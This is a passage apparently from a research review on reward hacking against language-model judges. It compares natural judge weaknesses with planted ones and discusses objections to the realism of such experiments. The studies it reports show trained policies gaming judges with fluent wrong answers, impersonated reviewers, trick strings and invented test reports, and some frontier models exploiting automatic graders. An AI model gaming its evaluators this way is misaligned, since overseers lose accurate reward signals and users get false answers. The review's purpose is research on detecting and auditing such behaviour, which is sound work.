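| Limited capability | Yes, when the policy is as strong as the judge or stronger | Yes | Close; fluent wrong answers and impersonated reviewers, with stalled or falling accuracy | Moderate, from few policies |
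| Hidden information | Yes, when the judge sees only the outcome | Yes for advice and logic puzzles | Plausible; ability can survive | Moderate for those tasks, absent for invented test reports |
| Missing criterion | Yes, in rubrics that barely mention accuracy | Little discovery needed, as the policy drifts | Close; long answers with more false claims | Moderate for accidental neglect, weak for deliberate removal |

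Limited capability and missing criteria are arguably the most realistic weaknesses. Researchers can study them using judges and rubrics much like those developers already have, without seeding the policy, but they can't predict exactly what it will learn. Hidden information may matter most for AI agents, whose work is hard to observe in full, but researchers have not yet run the key experiment. Bias is realistic when researchers copy it from an audited judge, and much less so when they reward an arbitrary word. Random noise is best used only for controls.

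### Objections to the realism of these experiments

One objection is that weak language models don't make the same mistakes as people. This is true of some errors, since no attentive person would accept a colon as the solution to an equation. High agreement on ordinary answers doesn't rule out such errors, as Zhao and colleagues' results show. But language models now supply many training rewards, so their mistakes are worth studying even if people don't share them. Fluent wrong answers are a better test of human oversight than trick strings, although part of Wen and colleagues' evidence that training makes such answers more convincing is in doubt.

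A second concern is that policy and judge often come from the same model family, which could make the policy unusually good at producing what its judge accepts. Most of the judges used by Lyu and colleagues descend from Qwen models, as does their policy. But exploitation does not require a shared origin. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, a Qwen policy fooled Llama and OLMo judges more than it fooled a Qwen judge of similar size.

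Judges from different developers also share errors. When one of Yue and Vance's four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. A majority vote of five judges therefore didn't help, and the trained models still refused 85% and 95% of the questions about capitals of former states. The choice of model family for the policy may be a bigger problem. In several experiments, Qwen models learned to cheat while Llama models resisted, so results from Qwen alone could exaggerate how readily policies exploit a judge.

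The last objection, that most experiments use small models and mathematics, is harder to answer. Some experiments cover other subjects, including factual questions, medical advice and shopping, and Huang and colleagues also saw reward hacking in general science. The largest policy in the arithmetic experiments had 32 billion parameters, and Kenton and colleagues used a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of 13 frontier models in which the models exploited automatic graders of tool use in 0% to 22.3% of cases. This shows that some large models exploit real graders, but not that they would learn the same flaws from a degraded judge. As Huang and colleagues suspected, larger policies may also find tricks that experiments with small policies can't reveal.

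### The case for artificial flaws

Realistic flaws are difficult to measure. When a weak judge leads a policy to write fluent wrong answers, experts have to decide which answers are wrong and whether the policy is exploiting the judge or has made a mistake. If a judge instead rewards a fixed phrase, a short program can count the phrase exactly, and researchers can vary the bonus without changing anything else. They can use such flaws to measure how a detector's success changes with the strength of the flaw. They can also rule out weak methods with little effort, because an audit that misses an obvious habit is unlikely to do better on a subtle one.

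Realism also matters less for some purposes. An experiment on how random errors slow learning needs accurate error rates more than a convincing assistant. For testing audits, *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes an approach proposed by Hubinger and colleagues of first studying parts of a problem in artificial cases, then gradually making the cases more realistic, with less "spoon-feeding" of the behaviour.

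Yue and Vance's experiment shows how the two approaches can work together. Using an ordinary judge, they found an error they had not thought of, but the judge's verdicts differed from the answer key in too many ways to identify the cause. They identified it by copying the verdicts and changing 12 of them. Researchers could study other natural errors in the same way. They would record a real judge's verdicts on the policy's answers, find a group of answers that it misgrades, and train one policy with the recorded verdicts and another with only that group corrected.
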